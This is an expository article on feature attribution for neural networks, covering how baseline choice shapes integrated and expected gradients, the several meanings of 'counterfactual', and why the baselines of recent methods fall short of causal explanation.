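# Counterfactual baselines as a route from gradient attribution to causal explanation

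## Gradient attribution, baselines and two meanings of counterfactual

Feature attribution explains a machine learning model's output for one input at a time. Suppose a neural network gives a photograph a high score for "goldfinch". An attribution method assigns each pixel a number, called its attribution, for how much that pixel raised or lowered the score. Engineers use maps of these numbers to find out whether a network has learned to recognize the bird or the leaves behind it, and medical researchers have applied attribution methods to retinal photographs and heart recordings.

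Many gradient attribution methods compare the input with a second one, called the baseline. For images, this has usually been a plain black picture. The attributions account for the difference between the model's scores for the two inputs, so the choice of baseline determines which difference is explained. Black images are easy to produce but have serious faults, so researchers have also tried noise, blurred copies, real training images and baselines learned from data. A 2025 proposal was to generate a counterfactual, a picture of the same case with something changed, in the hope that comparing the two would show what caused the output. Whether it can depends a good deal on what "counterfactual" means, and the word has at least three meanings in this literature.

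### Why the slope at the input can mislead

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which gives the slope of the output with respect to each feature. This works well in a linear model because each feature's slope is its coefficient and is the same everywhere. In a neural network, a feature that matters a great deal can have a slope close to zero at the input.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, showed this on GoogleNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It labelled one picture "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938. The pixels with the largest gradients were mostly to the left of and above the camera. Blacking out those areas raised the score slightly, to 0.9966, so the gradient had picked out pixels that the network did not need for this label.

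To see what had gone wrong, they took thirty random photographs, dimmed each one to black, and recorded the score as they restored the brightness. Every curve flattened, which is called saturation, and for most of the pictures this happened at about a fifth of full brightness. The steep part of the curve, where the score is largely determined, is therefore far below full brightness.

The problem appears even in a function of one variable, such as f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, so gradient attribution assigns no importance to x, even though setting x to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

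### Integrated gradients

The remedy is to collect slopes along the whole way up. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave it the form now in general use, integrated gradients (IG). For a model f, an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution to feature i is

IGᵢ(x, x′) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, x′ + α(x − x′) moves along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of f with respect to feature i at a point on that line, and the integral averages this slope over the line. The factor in front is the change in feature i from the baseline to the input, so the attribution is that change times the average slope. In the one-variable case, the change is 2 and the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is therefore ½, and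 the attribution to x is 1, which equals the rise in the output.

This agreement is general. IG has a property called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x, x′) = f(x) − f(x′)

Completeness follows from the chain rule. At any point on the line, the rate at which the output changes is the sum, over all features, of distance times slope. Adding up those rates from start to finish gives the total change in output, and adding up each feature's part separately gives its attribution. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of blends. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 blends to come within 5 percent of the integral. Completeness also provides a built-in check, because attributions that don't add up to the total change show that more blends are needed.

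Completeness is a limited guarantee, though, because it holds for any baseline and fixes the sum of the attributions but does not determine each input's share. For example, the function f = x₁ · x₂ has an output of 6 at the input (2, 3).

With the baseline (0, 0), the blend at α is (2α, 3α). The slope for x₁ is the current value of x₂, or 3α, which averages 1.5 along the line. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x₁ an attribution of 3. The slope for x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, and multiplying by the distance of 3 gives x₂ an attribution of 3 as well. With the baseline (2, 0), x₁ does not change, so its attribution is 0. The slope for x₂ is 2 all along the line, and multiplying by the distance of 3 gives x₂ an attribution of 6.

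| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The first two rows have the same model, input, baseline output and total, but changing the baseline takes x₁ from half the credit to none. Neither split is a mistake, since the first baseline treats both features as absent and the second treats x₁ as already present and only x₂ as absent. In the third row the total also changes, because the model already outputs 1 at that baseline.

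One could also replace the straight line between the two inputs with a curved path. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, distinguish the choice of path from the choice of baseline. Moving the baseline can change the total that needs explaining. Changing the path between fixed endpoints can only shift credit from one feature to another, and only where features interact, as x₁ and x₂ do here. If the model were a sum of one function of x₁ and another of x₂, every path would give the same answer. The choice of baseline therefore matters more. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the whole family of methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions of this kind, and that papers should report their assumptions along with the heatmap.

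A natural response is to stop relying on one baseline and average over many. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, called this expected gradients (EG):

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

Here E is the average over random draws of a baseline x′ from some distribution, typically the training data, and a position α between 0 and 1. A modified form of completeness still holds, in which the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the average output over the baselines. In the product example, drawing the baselines (0, 0) and (2, 0) with equal probability would give x₁ a credit of 1.5 and x₂ a credit of 4.5.

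EG scored higher than IG on 17 of the 18 tests that Erion and colleagues ran on synthetic data, mostly by small margins. EG needs more samples to converge, and the user still has to choose a distribution of baselines.

### What a missing feature looks like

Sundararajan and colleagues justify comparing with a baseline by appealing to the way people assign blame. When people hold something responsible for an outcome, they imagine the outcome without it. The baseline represents this absence, which is called missingness. Missingness is harder to define for a network than for people, because a person can be absent from a meeting but a pixel always has some value, even when it is black.

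*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) describes a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient whose blood sugar is 0. With a baseline of all zeros, the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0, so blood sugar gets no credit for the model's prediction of danger, even though such a reading would be fatal.

The same thing happens with images, where it is called baseline blindness. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit, however much the network relies on them. Any other single-colour baseline has the same problem with its own colour, so a white baseline gives no credit to the white parts. This is a serious problem in medical imaging, where darkness can be the symptom. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) give the example of pressure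 recordings of the oesophagus, in which low values mean that the normal muscle contractions have failed to occur. A baseline of zeros matches these low values, so they get no credit when they should get the most.

Kavak and Wachinger quantified this. One of their measures removes random groups of pixels and correlates the drop in the network's score with the credit those pixels received. For IG from a black baseline, the correlation averaged 0.024 over three image collections and two networks, and it was 0.001 for one of the networks on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs. Averaging IG over 16 random-noise baselines raised the mean correlation to 0.207, which is more than eight times as strong but still weak.

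Blurred and noise baselines also have defects. Blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so a blurred baseline biases attribution towards edges and fine texture over smooth areas. A single noise image will match the input at some pixels by chance, and those pixels receive no attribution, which is one reason to average over many draws.

A more general complaint is that such baselines take the model to inputs unlike any it saw in training. Realistic inputs fill only a small region of all possible pixel combinations, called the data manifold, and a network's gradients outside that region may mean very little. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue that a baseline far from the data makes attributions unreliable and much the same for inputs of either class. Using real training images as baselines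 does not fully solve this, because a halfway blend of two patients' chest X-rays does not show any real patient. When Geiger and colleagues tried the usual baselines on brain scans, 82 percent of the attribution fell outside the region annotated as diseased with uniform noise, compared with 65 percent with all zeros.

The importance of the complaint is less clear than it seems. Gaussian noise looks nothing like a photograph, yet averaged Gaussian noise came first on seven of the nine measures among the 15 methods that Kavak and Wachinger compared. Even a single noise image did as well as or better than baselines from large generative models, without the computation those models require. This does not quite contradict the medical-scan result, which came from a single draw of noise, because Kavak and Wachinger used everyday photographs, averaged over 16 draws and relied on different measures.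 But the results do rule out the simple argument that a map will be poor unless its baseline looks realistic.

The better argument for realistic baselines is that they make the comparison easier to interpret. Geiger and colleagues distinguish two levels of missingness. Basic missingness requires only that the model's score for the class in question be close to neutral at the baseline, which black, blurred and noise baselines are all meant to achieve. Semantic missingness also requires the baseline to lie on the data manifold and be close to the input. For a diseased scan, that means a healthy version of the same scan. A doctor can make sense of the difference in score between the same patient ill and well, whereas the difference between a patient's scan and random noise is hard to interpret even when the attribution map looks good.

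Geiger and colleagues call such a baseline a counterfactual, and this is where the word starts to cause trouble.

### Causal counterfactuals and decision counterfactuals

In the theory of causation, "counterfactual" has a strict meaning based on a structural causal model (SCM). An SCM has one equation for each variable, which computes it from its causes and a background factor that stands for everything the model leaves out. Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, illustrate SCMs with a standard example about a slippery floor. The season affects whether it rains and whether the neighbours run their sprinkler, which they program only for the dry months. Rain or the sprinkler makes the floor wet, and a wet floor is slippery. The background factor for rain is the chance variation in the day's weather.

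An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. For example, do(sprinkler = off) means turning the sprinkler off. Observing that the sprinkler is off is evidence that the rainy season has come, and so a reason to expect rain, whereas turning it off yourself gives you no information about the weather. In the model, the intervention replaces the sprinkler's equation with a fixed value, which removes the link from season to sprinkler.

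A causal counterfactual applies an intervention to one particular case. For example, if it has not rained today, the sprinkler was on and the floor was slippery, we can ask whether the floor would have been slippery with the sprinkler off. The calculation has three steps, which *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists as abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the background factors from what happened, here a day without rain. Action switches the sprinkler off in the model, and prediction runs the equations again with the same background factors. With no rain and no sprinkler, the floor would have been dry rather than slippery. An intervention alone would have left the weather to chance, whereas the counterfactual keeps that day's weather. In the same way, a counterfactual image would have to keep the particular patient's anatomy.

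Explainable AI mostly uses the word for something else, the decision counterfactual. It is the input closest to the original that the model classifies differently. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) writes it as a search:

find the x* that minimises d(x*, x), subject to f(x*) = y*

where d measures distance and y* is a label other than the one the model gave. No causal model appears anywhere in this definition. The idea goes back to 2014 and to a classifier that flagged websites with adult content. The explanation for a flagged page was the set of words that would have changed the verdict had they not been there.

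*From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of counterfactuals, which are if-then statements with an unrealised "if". In causal inference, researchers choose the "if" in advance and try to find out the "then". A decision counterfactual starts from the "then", a different decision, and searches for an "if" that produces it. In the paper's hiring example, whether an applicant's race affects the chance of an interview is a causal question. "If your résumé had mentioned Python and AI, the model would have invited you" is a decision counterfactual. It can be true of the model even if learning Python would not make the applicant more likely to do the job well.

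A model's prediction is always an effect of its input, but the real outcome may not be. For example, disease causes the shadow on an X-ray, so erasing the shadow changes the prediction but leaves the patient just as ill.

Parafita and Vitrià also object that the search for a decision counterfactual can change too much. Suppose a network guesses gender from faces and is given a photograph of a woman. The nearest picture that the network labels "man" might add a beard, shorter hair and a heavier jaw, because these tend to occur together in the data, and nobody could then tell which of them changed the score. The causal version would give the same person a beard, along with anything a beard itself causes, and then look at the score. The objection is fair, but it assumes that someone has the right causal model, and in many applications nobody does. Some authors are stricter and refuse to call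 the decision kind counterfactuals at all.

The third meaning comes from the history of IG. "Gradients of Counterfactuals" (Sundararajan et al., 2016) uses the word for scaled-down copies of the input, such as the same photograph at every brightness from black to full. IG passes through these copies on its way from a black baseline to the input. Producing them involves no intervention on a cause and no search for a different label. The title could easily mislead readers into thinking that IG has been a causal method from the start.

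Sarpong and Commey hold that all gradient-based attributions are associational, and become causal only under assumptions about how the data were generated that papers rarely state and that rarely hold. This is slightly too strong for the network itself, because its output depends on its input pixels, anyone can set those pixels to new values, and f(x) − f(x′) correctly gives the resulting difference in output. They are right about anything beyond the network, such as whether the disease or the scanner is behind a high score. Using a decision counterfactual as the baseline does not make the attribution causal in this wider sense. Using a causal counterfactual might, if the causal model is sound and someone has decided which of several causal effects the attribution should explain.

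### Faithfulness and plausibility

Changing the baseline nearly always changes the attribution map, and people tend to prefer the map that looks right. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) guards against this by distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what drives the model's output, and plausible if it agrees with what people expect to matter. It can be either without being the other, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, because nobody has a reason to doubt it.

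An attribution map can look wrong and still be faithful to the network. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reports on a network trained to read handwritten digits, with a small patch added to the top left corner of every image. The patch was black for a 0, white for a 9 and a matching shade of grey for each digit in between. The network was right more than 99 percent of the time. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produces an attractive outline of the digit. Expected gradients (EG) highlights the corner instead, which looks like an error. But removing the patch from the test images showed that the network had relied heavily on it, as the EG map indicated.

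A similar problem appears without a planted patch. In Kavak and Wachinger's comparison, the popular method Guided Grad-CAM put its highest-scoring pixel on the right object 91 percent of the time. But the correlation between its credits and the actual drops in score was about zero, and its maps changed little when the researchers asked about a different class, so it was finding objects regardless of what the network was doing. The medical results above deserve some caution for the same reason, because they were judged by overlap with an annotated region, which measures plausibility, as Geiger and colleagues themselves point out.

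Faithfulness is much harder to measure, because nobody can directly check why a network produced its output. Researchers use indirect measures, such as deleting the top-ranked pixels and seeing how the score changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these measures rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results can vary across tasks and models. The digit experiment gave a clear answer because the experimenters had added the patch themselves and knew where to look.

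## Baselines built from learned priors

Black-image and random-noise baselines are not based on what realistic data look like. A natural improvement is to learn a description of typical data and build the baseline from it. Guo and Gong (2025), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability Through Deep Prior-Guided Expected Gradients*, tried this with a method called DeepPrior-EG. A prior describes what to expect before seeing a particular case, and theirs is a probability model of a network's internal features. They doubted that averaging over training images, as expected gradients (EG) usually does, represents a missing feature. The idea of extending such baselines to causal explanation also comes from their paper.

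### How DeepPrior-EG works

The method starts from the last convolutional layer of an image network, the final stage that preserves where things are in the image. At each position on a coarse grid, this layer outputs a list of numbers, called a feature vector, that describes the surrounding patch of the image. In ResNet50, one of the two networks in the paper, the grid is 7 by 7 for a standard-size photograph, and each vector has 2,048 numbers.

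Guo and Gong then fit a probability model to these vectors. The simpler version is a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions with an average vector μ and a matrix Σ that records how the features vary together. It gives the vector Fᵢ at position i the density

P(Fᵢ) = exp(−½ (Fᵢ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (Fᵢ − μ)) / ((2π)^(C/2) |Σ|^(1/2))

where C is the number of features. The density is highest at the average and falls as a vector gets less typical. The second version, a Bayesian Gaussian mixture, combines several bell curves and infers from the data how many it needs. From the mixture, Guo and Gong take the probability that each position belongs to each curve.

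Finally, they enlarge the resulting map to the size of the image, subtract it from an ordinary EG baseline and run EG from there:

x′prior = x′ − p_prior

EG's form of completeness carries over to the adjusted baselines.

This recipe omits two steps. If all 2,048 features were uncorrelated with a variance of 1, the density of even the most typical vector would be about 10⁻⁸¹⁷, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Guo and Gong must have rescaled the map, but they do not describe how. The mixture also gives each position several probabilities that add up to 1, and they do not explain how they turned these into a single number to subtract.

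The subtraction doesn't produce a realistic image either. The prior describes features, but the method subtracts in pixel space and has no step that turns a typical feature vector back into an image. If the original baseline is a training photograph, the new one is the same photograph darkened in smooth patches.

In a linear model where wᵢ is the slope for pixel i, EG credits that pixel with wᵢ times the difference between the input and the average baseline. Subtracting pᵢ from the baseline increases the difference by pᵢ, so the credit changes by wᵢpᵢ. The credit barely changes where the map is close to zero. In this case the prior only shifts the credit where the map is high, although Guo and Gong describe it as a filter that suppresses the background. If the map is high over the bird, the bird may stand out more in the heatmap, partly because of the map. But the map may be high elsewhere,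 because a single Gaussian gives its highest density to the most typical features, and in a photograph of a small bird those are probably the features of the sky.

The paper's own medical example has the same problem. Guo and Gong propose replacing the zero baseline in the blood-sugar case described earlier with a clinical reference of about 5 mmol/L. That is a good idea, but their formula doesn't produce that baseline. It subtracts a probability from 0, so the result can't be lower than −1, and their worked arithmetic changes the difference for a patient at 9 mmol/L from 9 − 0 to 9 − (−1). The new baseline is an impossible glucose level and is further from 5 than the old one. With a baseline of 5, the difference would be 0 for a healthy patient at 5 and 4 for the patient at 9, but the formula gives 6 and 10.

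### Results on ImageNet

Guo and Gong tested the method on 600 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 12 classes, with the networks ResNet50 and VGG16. For their main measures, they masked or restored features in order of attribution, tracked the network's output, and took the area under the resulting curve. The "keep" scores start from a masked image and restore features, while the "remove" scores start from the original image and mask them. Each score has three versions, for features with positive attribution, negative attribution, and the largest attribution of either sign.

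| Score | ResNet50, EG | ResNet50, mixture prior | VGG16, EG | VGG16, mixture prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep positive | 1.0952 | 1.1193 | 1.2418 | 1.2603 |
| Keep negative | −1.1014 | −1.1279 | −1.2390 | −1.2412 |
| Keep absolute | 0.9653 | 0.9580 | 1.0217 | 1.0244 |
| Remove positive | 1.2502 | 1.2224 | 2.4655 | 2.3692 |
| Remove negative | −1.2558 | −1.2340 | −2.4639 | −2.3510 |
| Remove absolute | 1.4305 | 1.4361 | 2.8490 | 2.7601 |

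All of these differences are under 5 percent, and it is hard to tell which of them are improvements. Guo and Gong define a larger value as better on every score. By that rule, the mixture prior beats EG on three of the six scores for each network. But when they discuss VGG16, they say the mixture prior wins on remove-positive and remove-absolute, where it has the lowest values of the four methods they compared.

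Perhaps they reasoned that masking important pixels should make the output fall quickly, which gives a smaller area. That reading of those scores is sensible, but for ResNet50 they count a larger remove-absolute score as an advantage. If lower values are consistently treated as better for keep-negative, remove-positive and remove-absolute, the mixture prior beats EG on four of the six scores for ResNet50 and on all six for VGG16. The results may therefore be better than the paper's definitions suggest.

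EG and the mixture prior score almost the same on a second pair of measures, insertion and deletion. Insertion adds pixels to a blank image in order of importance, and higher scores are better. Deletion removes pixels from the photograph in the same order, and lower scores are better. Both methods score 0.6849 on insertion, while on deletion EG scores 0.1206 and the mixture prior 0.1202. Guo and Gong conclude that the EG family beats the older method LIME on both measures, but LIME has the better deletion score, at 0.1127.

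Guo and Gong also report a significance test for the keep-positive score, with p < 0.001 and a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.026 to 0.062 for the gain. The observed gains, 0.0241 on ResNet50 and 0.0185 on VGG16, both fall below that interval. For the test, they assumed standard deviations of 0.1 for EG and 0.2 for their own method instead of using the measured spread of the scores. With 600 images and independent scores, those assumptions give an interval 0.036 wide, exactly the width they report. Centring the interval on the ResNet50 gain would give roughly 0.006 to 0.042 and a one-sided p of about 0.004. For VGG16, the interval would barely exclude zero. The improvement could still be real, but a test based on assumed standard deviations can't establish it.

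The case for the method therefore relies on its heatmaps, in which attribution moves from the background to the object. Guo and Gong take this as a sign of faithfulness because a network's features should ideally be about the object, but this is an argument from plausibility. When both networks mistook an American egret for a crane, Guo and Gong called the resulting explanations suboptimal and blamed the wrong prediction, although a faithful heatmap should show whatever led to the mistake.

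The last experiment used digit-recognition networks trained with a penalty on uneven attributions. Networks trained with the prior-based version kept more of their accuracy on noisy test images. This robustness is useful, but it is not evidence that the attributions are faithful.

### The proposal for counterfactual baselines

The proposal takes up one sentence of the conclusion, where Guo and Gong write that their approach "can be extended to causal explanation scenarios through counterfactual baseline generation" and add that their way of building priors could inform methods based on interventions. They give no causal model, no procedure for generating the baseline and no experiment. Neither this sentence nor the significance test appears in their March 2025 preprint, so they probably added both during revision. A search for the method by name turns up copies of the paper but no follow-up.

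A learned prior could plausibly help keep a generated counterfactual realistic. But it could not determine which counterfactual is the causal one, because a probability density describes which features occur together, not what would happen if someone changed one of them.

### Neutral predictions

Other researchers have looked for a principled baseline by starting from the model's output. The idea goes back to the original integrated gradients (IG) paper, where Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline for which the model's prediction is neutral, such as a black image in object recognition.

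Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, makes this precise. The explanation should answer why the model predicts f(x) and not a neutral value f₀, which is the average outcome in a regression and the overall class frequencies in a classifier. Many different inputs can have the prediction f₀, so picking one of them would be arbitrary. Canonical IG averages over all of them, in proportion to how common they are in the data:

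A(x) = E[IG(x, X₀) | f(X₀) = f₀]

Few real inputs have a prediction of exactly f₀. Hentschel therefore weights each training input by how close its prediction is to f₀, then adjusts the weights so that the average prediction is exactly neutral. Every baseline is a real data point, and the method needs no model of what images look like. *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (2026) applies the same argument to Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit.

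Hentschel gives the example f = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is 2, but the prediction at the average input (0, 0) is only 1, so the average input is not a neutral baseline. EG's attributions sum to the right total, and each feature's attribution averages about 0 over many inputs. Canonical IG's attributions sum to the same total but average +0.44 for x₁ and −0.44 for x₂, because inputs with a neutral prediction tend to have a higher x₂ than a typical input.

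On real data, the choice made less difference on average than in individual cases. For small images of handwritten digits, the average importance of each pixel under canonical IG had a correlation of 0.989 with EG and about 0.75 with a black baseline. But canonical IG and EG ranked the same pixel as most important in only 55 percent of images. On house-price data, canonical IG took 1.5 seconds to process 1,000 houses, while EG took 18.7 seconds. Hentschel did not test which method was more faithful.

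Another difficulty is that a classifier's reference set may be neutral only on average. The digit network was right 98.1 percent of the time, so it probably gave very few real digits nearly equal odds across the ten classes. If so, the reference set consists largely of digits that the network classified confidently.

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, avoid this by changing the input until the model assigns every class the same probability, which is the state of maximum entropy. Tan (2022) had proposed the same standard for baselines in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*. FRInGe computes the shortest route from the actual prediction to the uniform one, using a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, and then adjusts the image step by step so that its prediction follows that route. The final image is the baseline. The resulting attribution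 explains why the model predicts this class rather than assigning all classes equal probability.

In practice, the image often doesn't reach the target prediction, which is as uncertain as an even choice among 1,000 classes. On ResNet-50, the final prediction was on average about as uncertain as an even choice among 88 classes, even without a cap on the size of each step. Adding the cap made the path easier to integrate but generally left the endpoint further from its target. FRInGe was also 5 to 22 times slower than IG with 300 steps.

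A more basic problem appeared when Martino and Tschiatschek removed the parts of the method that keep changes smooth. In one example, the prediction changed substantially while the image looked almost the same, with only fine speckles added. A neutral prediction therefore does not guarantee that anything recognisable has been removed from the image.

With the smoothing, FRInGe had the best average on one insertion measure for five of six networks, in a comparison with ten existing methods. This measure reflects how well the size of the attributions matches the change in the network's confidence. A method based on blurring did better on the ordinary insertion and deletion scores, possibly because the tests also removed pixels by blurring them.

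### Weighting and unlearning

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, keep simple baselines and try to identify which ones suit a given image. They use black, white, two plain colours taken from the image, and two random-noise images. For each baseline, they compute an IG map and estimate how many of its top pixels they must mask to halve the model's score. Baselines that need fewer masked pixels get more weight, so one that needs 1,000 gets four times the weight of one that needs 4,000.

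Weighting the baselines separately for each image improved the deletion score by an average of 27 percent over equal weighting across seven networks, but took about 5.7 times as long to run. The comparison is somewhat circular, because the method gives more weight to baselines whose top pixels quickly lower the network's score, and the deletion test measures much the same thing. Overlap with the outlined object also improved by 12 percent, but overlap measures plausibility. Tran and colleagues call their weighting criterion a proxy, not a measure of true causal relevance. The attributions are also harder to interpret, because each image has its own mixture of baselines. An attribution shows which pixels distinguish the image from the plain baselines that worked best for it.

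The remaining approach derives the baseline from unlearning. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, adjust the weights of a copy of the network by one step in the direction that most increases its error on the image. They then alter the image slightly until the original network responds to it as the weakened copy responded to the unaltered image. This altered image is the baseline, so the attribution explains the part of the original network's response that the weakened copy has lost.

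The method, called UNI, did well on most tests. On ResNet-18, its insertion score was 0.64, compared with 0.26 for ordinary IG, and its deletion score was 0.06, compared with IG's 0.10. On a correlation measure like Kavak and Wachinger's, UNI led or tied on five of six networks, although its correlations were only 0.06 to 0.18.

It is less clear what is missing from a UNI baseline. Choi and colleagues limit the total change to the image to 0.25, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. Spread over a photograph of standard size, that is less than a fifth of one grey level per colour value, too little to see. They report that their baselines can erase important features, which is hard to reconcile with such a small change unless they scaled the limit in a way their algorithm leaves out. If the limit applies as written, the baseline is close to an adversarial example, an image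 with invisible changes that mislead a network.

### Why none of these is an intervention

All of these baselines depend on the model's outputs, its features or pixel values, whereas an intervention starts from a cause in the world, such as a disease.

Suppose a model reads chest X-rays and adds two features, a shadow S and a hospital's printed marker M, each either 0 or 1. Disease causes the shadow and has no effect on the marker. The two features are independent, and each is present in half of all scans, so the average output is 1. The output for a patient with both is 2. Without the disease, this patient's scan would have the marker but no shadow, so the baseline is (S, M) = (0, 1). The output there is 1, and IG assigns the whole difference to the shadow.

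Canonical IG compares the patient with scans whose output is neutral. Half of those have only the marker and half have only the shadow, so each feature gets a credit of ½. A method like FRInGe or UNI, which changes the scan itself until the output falls to 1, would lower both features equally and reach the same split. Weighted IG can only choose among its plain references, and none of them shows what this patient's scan would look like in good health. DeepPrior-EG would shift its baselines according to how typical each feature is, regardless of what caused the feature.

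The even split correctly explains why this score is above average, but it doesn't tell a doctor how much of the score is due to the disease. A stricter definition of neutrality would not help, because the output is 1 at all of these baselines except the plain references and those of DeepPrior-EG. Singling out (0, 1) requires knowing that disease produces the shadow and does not affect the marker, and none of the five methods provides a way to include that knowledge.

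## Choosing which causal effect to explain

Even if we know that disease produces the shadow but not the marker, "What caused this score?" has several correct answers, depending on what we change and what else we allow to change with it.

A made-up example with two features shows the difference. A gardener's model scores plants. X1 is the amount of fertiliser a plant received, X2 is its height, and in the garden

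X2 = 2·X1 + U

where U is the background factor, which covers the seed, the soil and everything else. The model ignores fertiliser and outputs the height, so F = X2. One plant has X1 = 1 and X2 = 3, which means its U is 1.

If this plant's fertiliser is set to 0 and its height stays at 3, the score doesn't change. If its height responds to the change, the height becomes 2·0 + 1 = 1 and the score falls by 2. Integrated gradients (IG) from the baseline (0, 0) gives attributions of (0, 3), because the slope of F is 0 for X1 and 1 for X2. The 3 is larger than the fall of 2 because it includes a unit of height that the plant would have had without any fertiliser.

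### Four effects

The literature on explaining models deals with at least four effects, often without saying which.

| Effect | What changes | What one needs to know | Removing the fertiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on the output | One input value, with the other inputs fixed | The model | No change |
| Total effect on the output | A feature and whatever it causes in other features | The model and the causal links among the features | Score falls by 2 |
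| Concept effect on the output | Something in the world that no single input records | The model and how the concept shapes the input | Score falls by 2, if a model working from photographs judges height correctly |
| Effect on the real outcome | A feature, and through it the outcome itself | The causal links between features and outcome | The model can't tell |

The direct effect is the easiest to find, because anyone with access to the model can change one input and rerun it. Finding the total effect requires a structural causal model (SCM) of the features. In *Causal Dependence Plots*, Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023) add the model's prediction to such an SCM as another variable, then intervene on a feature and trace the effects through to the prediction. The SCM does not have to include the real outcome. They also prove that partial dependence plots, a popular tool that varies one input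 and leaves the others as they were in the data, show only direct effects.

A concept effect matters when the inputs are pixels or words. If the gardener's model worked from photographs, no pixel would be "fertiliser". Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

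where I is the image and E averages over images. They tested the idea on pictures of a single bar, which a network had to label as horizontal or vertical. In the training set, 90 percent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 percent of the vertical ones were green. The network nevertheless learned to ignore colour, and recolouring the bars left its predictions unchanged, so the CaCE of colour was 0. TCAV, an explanation method based on correlation, gave colour a score of 1.0. *LIBERTy* applies the same idea to individual texts: this 2026 benchmark compares a language model's prediction for a text with its prediction for a counterfactual version in which one concept differs.

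Goyal and colleagues assume that one can change a concept and leave all the others alone. They point out that this assumption fails when two concepts exclude each other. It also makes the measured effect depend on which concepts are listed. If "tall" is listed, switching off "fertilised" leaves the plant tall, and the concept effect of fertiliser on the gardener's model is 0. If "tall" is not listed, the process that produces the image can make the unfertilised plant shorter, and the effect is 2. Someone therefore has to decide whether height is a separate concept or part of what fertiliser does.

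We can't infer from any of these effects what would happen outside the computer. Suppose the real outcome is the size of the harvest, Y, and the model predicts it perfectly. In one garden, height produces the harvest, so Y = X2. In another, fertiliser and soil produce the harvest directly, by Y = 2·X1 + U, and height is a by-product. The data and the model are the same for both gardens, so no attribution method can distinguish them. But cutting this plant down to nothing would reduce the harvest by 3 in the first garden and by 0 in the second.

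The model's direct effect can even have the wrong sign. Loftus and colleagues simulated graduates' salaries from their parents' income and their school's funding, in arbitrary units. Funding was 2 × income³ and salary was funding − income², plus some noise in each. With funding fixed, raising income from 0 to 1 lowers the salary by 1. Letting funding respond adds 2, so the salary rises by 1 overall. They trained a random forest on these data. With funding fixed, its predicted salary rose with income where the true salary fell, probably because income and funding rise together, so the data contain few cases that separate their effects.

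A model can also ignore a genuine cause. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives the example of a chain in which X determines M and M determines Y. Once M is known, X adds nothing to the prediction of Y, although changing X would change Y. The gardener's model in the first garden is such a case. Assigning the feature at random is the reliable way to learn its effect on the real outcome. Raskutti and colleagues prove that a randomly assigned feature is unrelated to the outcome exactly when it has no causal effect on it, provided that every value of interest has some chance of being assigned and that assigning a value works the same way as having it. A randomised fertiliser trial would meet those conditions and wouldn't need an attribution method.

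In many prediction tasks, such as reading X-rays for signs of disease, no feature affects the real outcome. *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes that do-Shapley, which divides a real outcome among the features that cause it, gives no feature any credit in such tasks. Features still affect the model's score, so an explanation of the score can give them credit.

### What integrated gradients measures

IG is closest to the direct effect. Atticus Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in an appendix to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, spell out its causal meaning by writing the slope as the result of a small intervention. (This is not the Geiger who wrote about missingness.) At a point x^α on the line between baseline and input, raise feature i by a tiny amount ε, leave the other features where they are, and divide the change in the output by ε:

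IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ lim(ε→0) [f(x^α with feature i raised by ε) − f(x^α)] / ε dα

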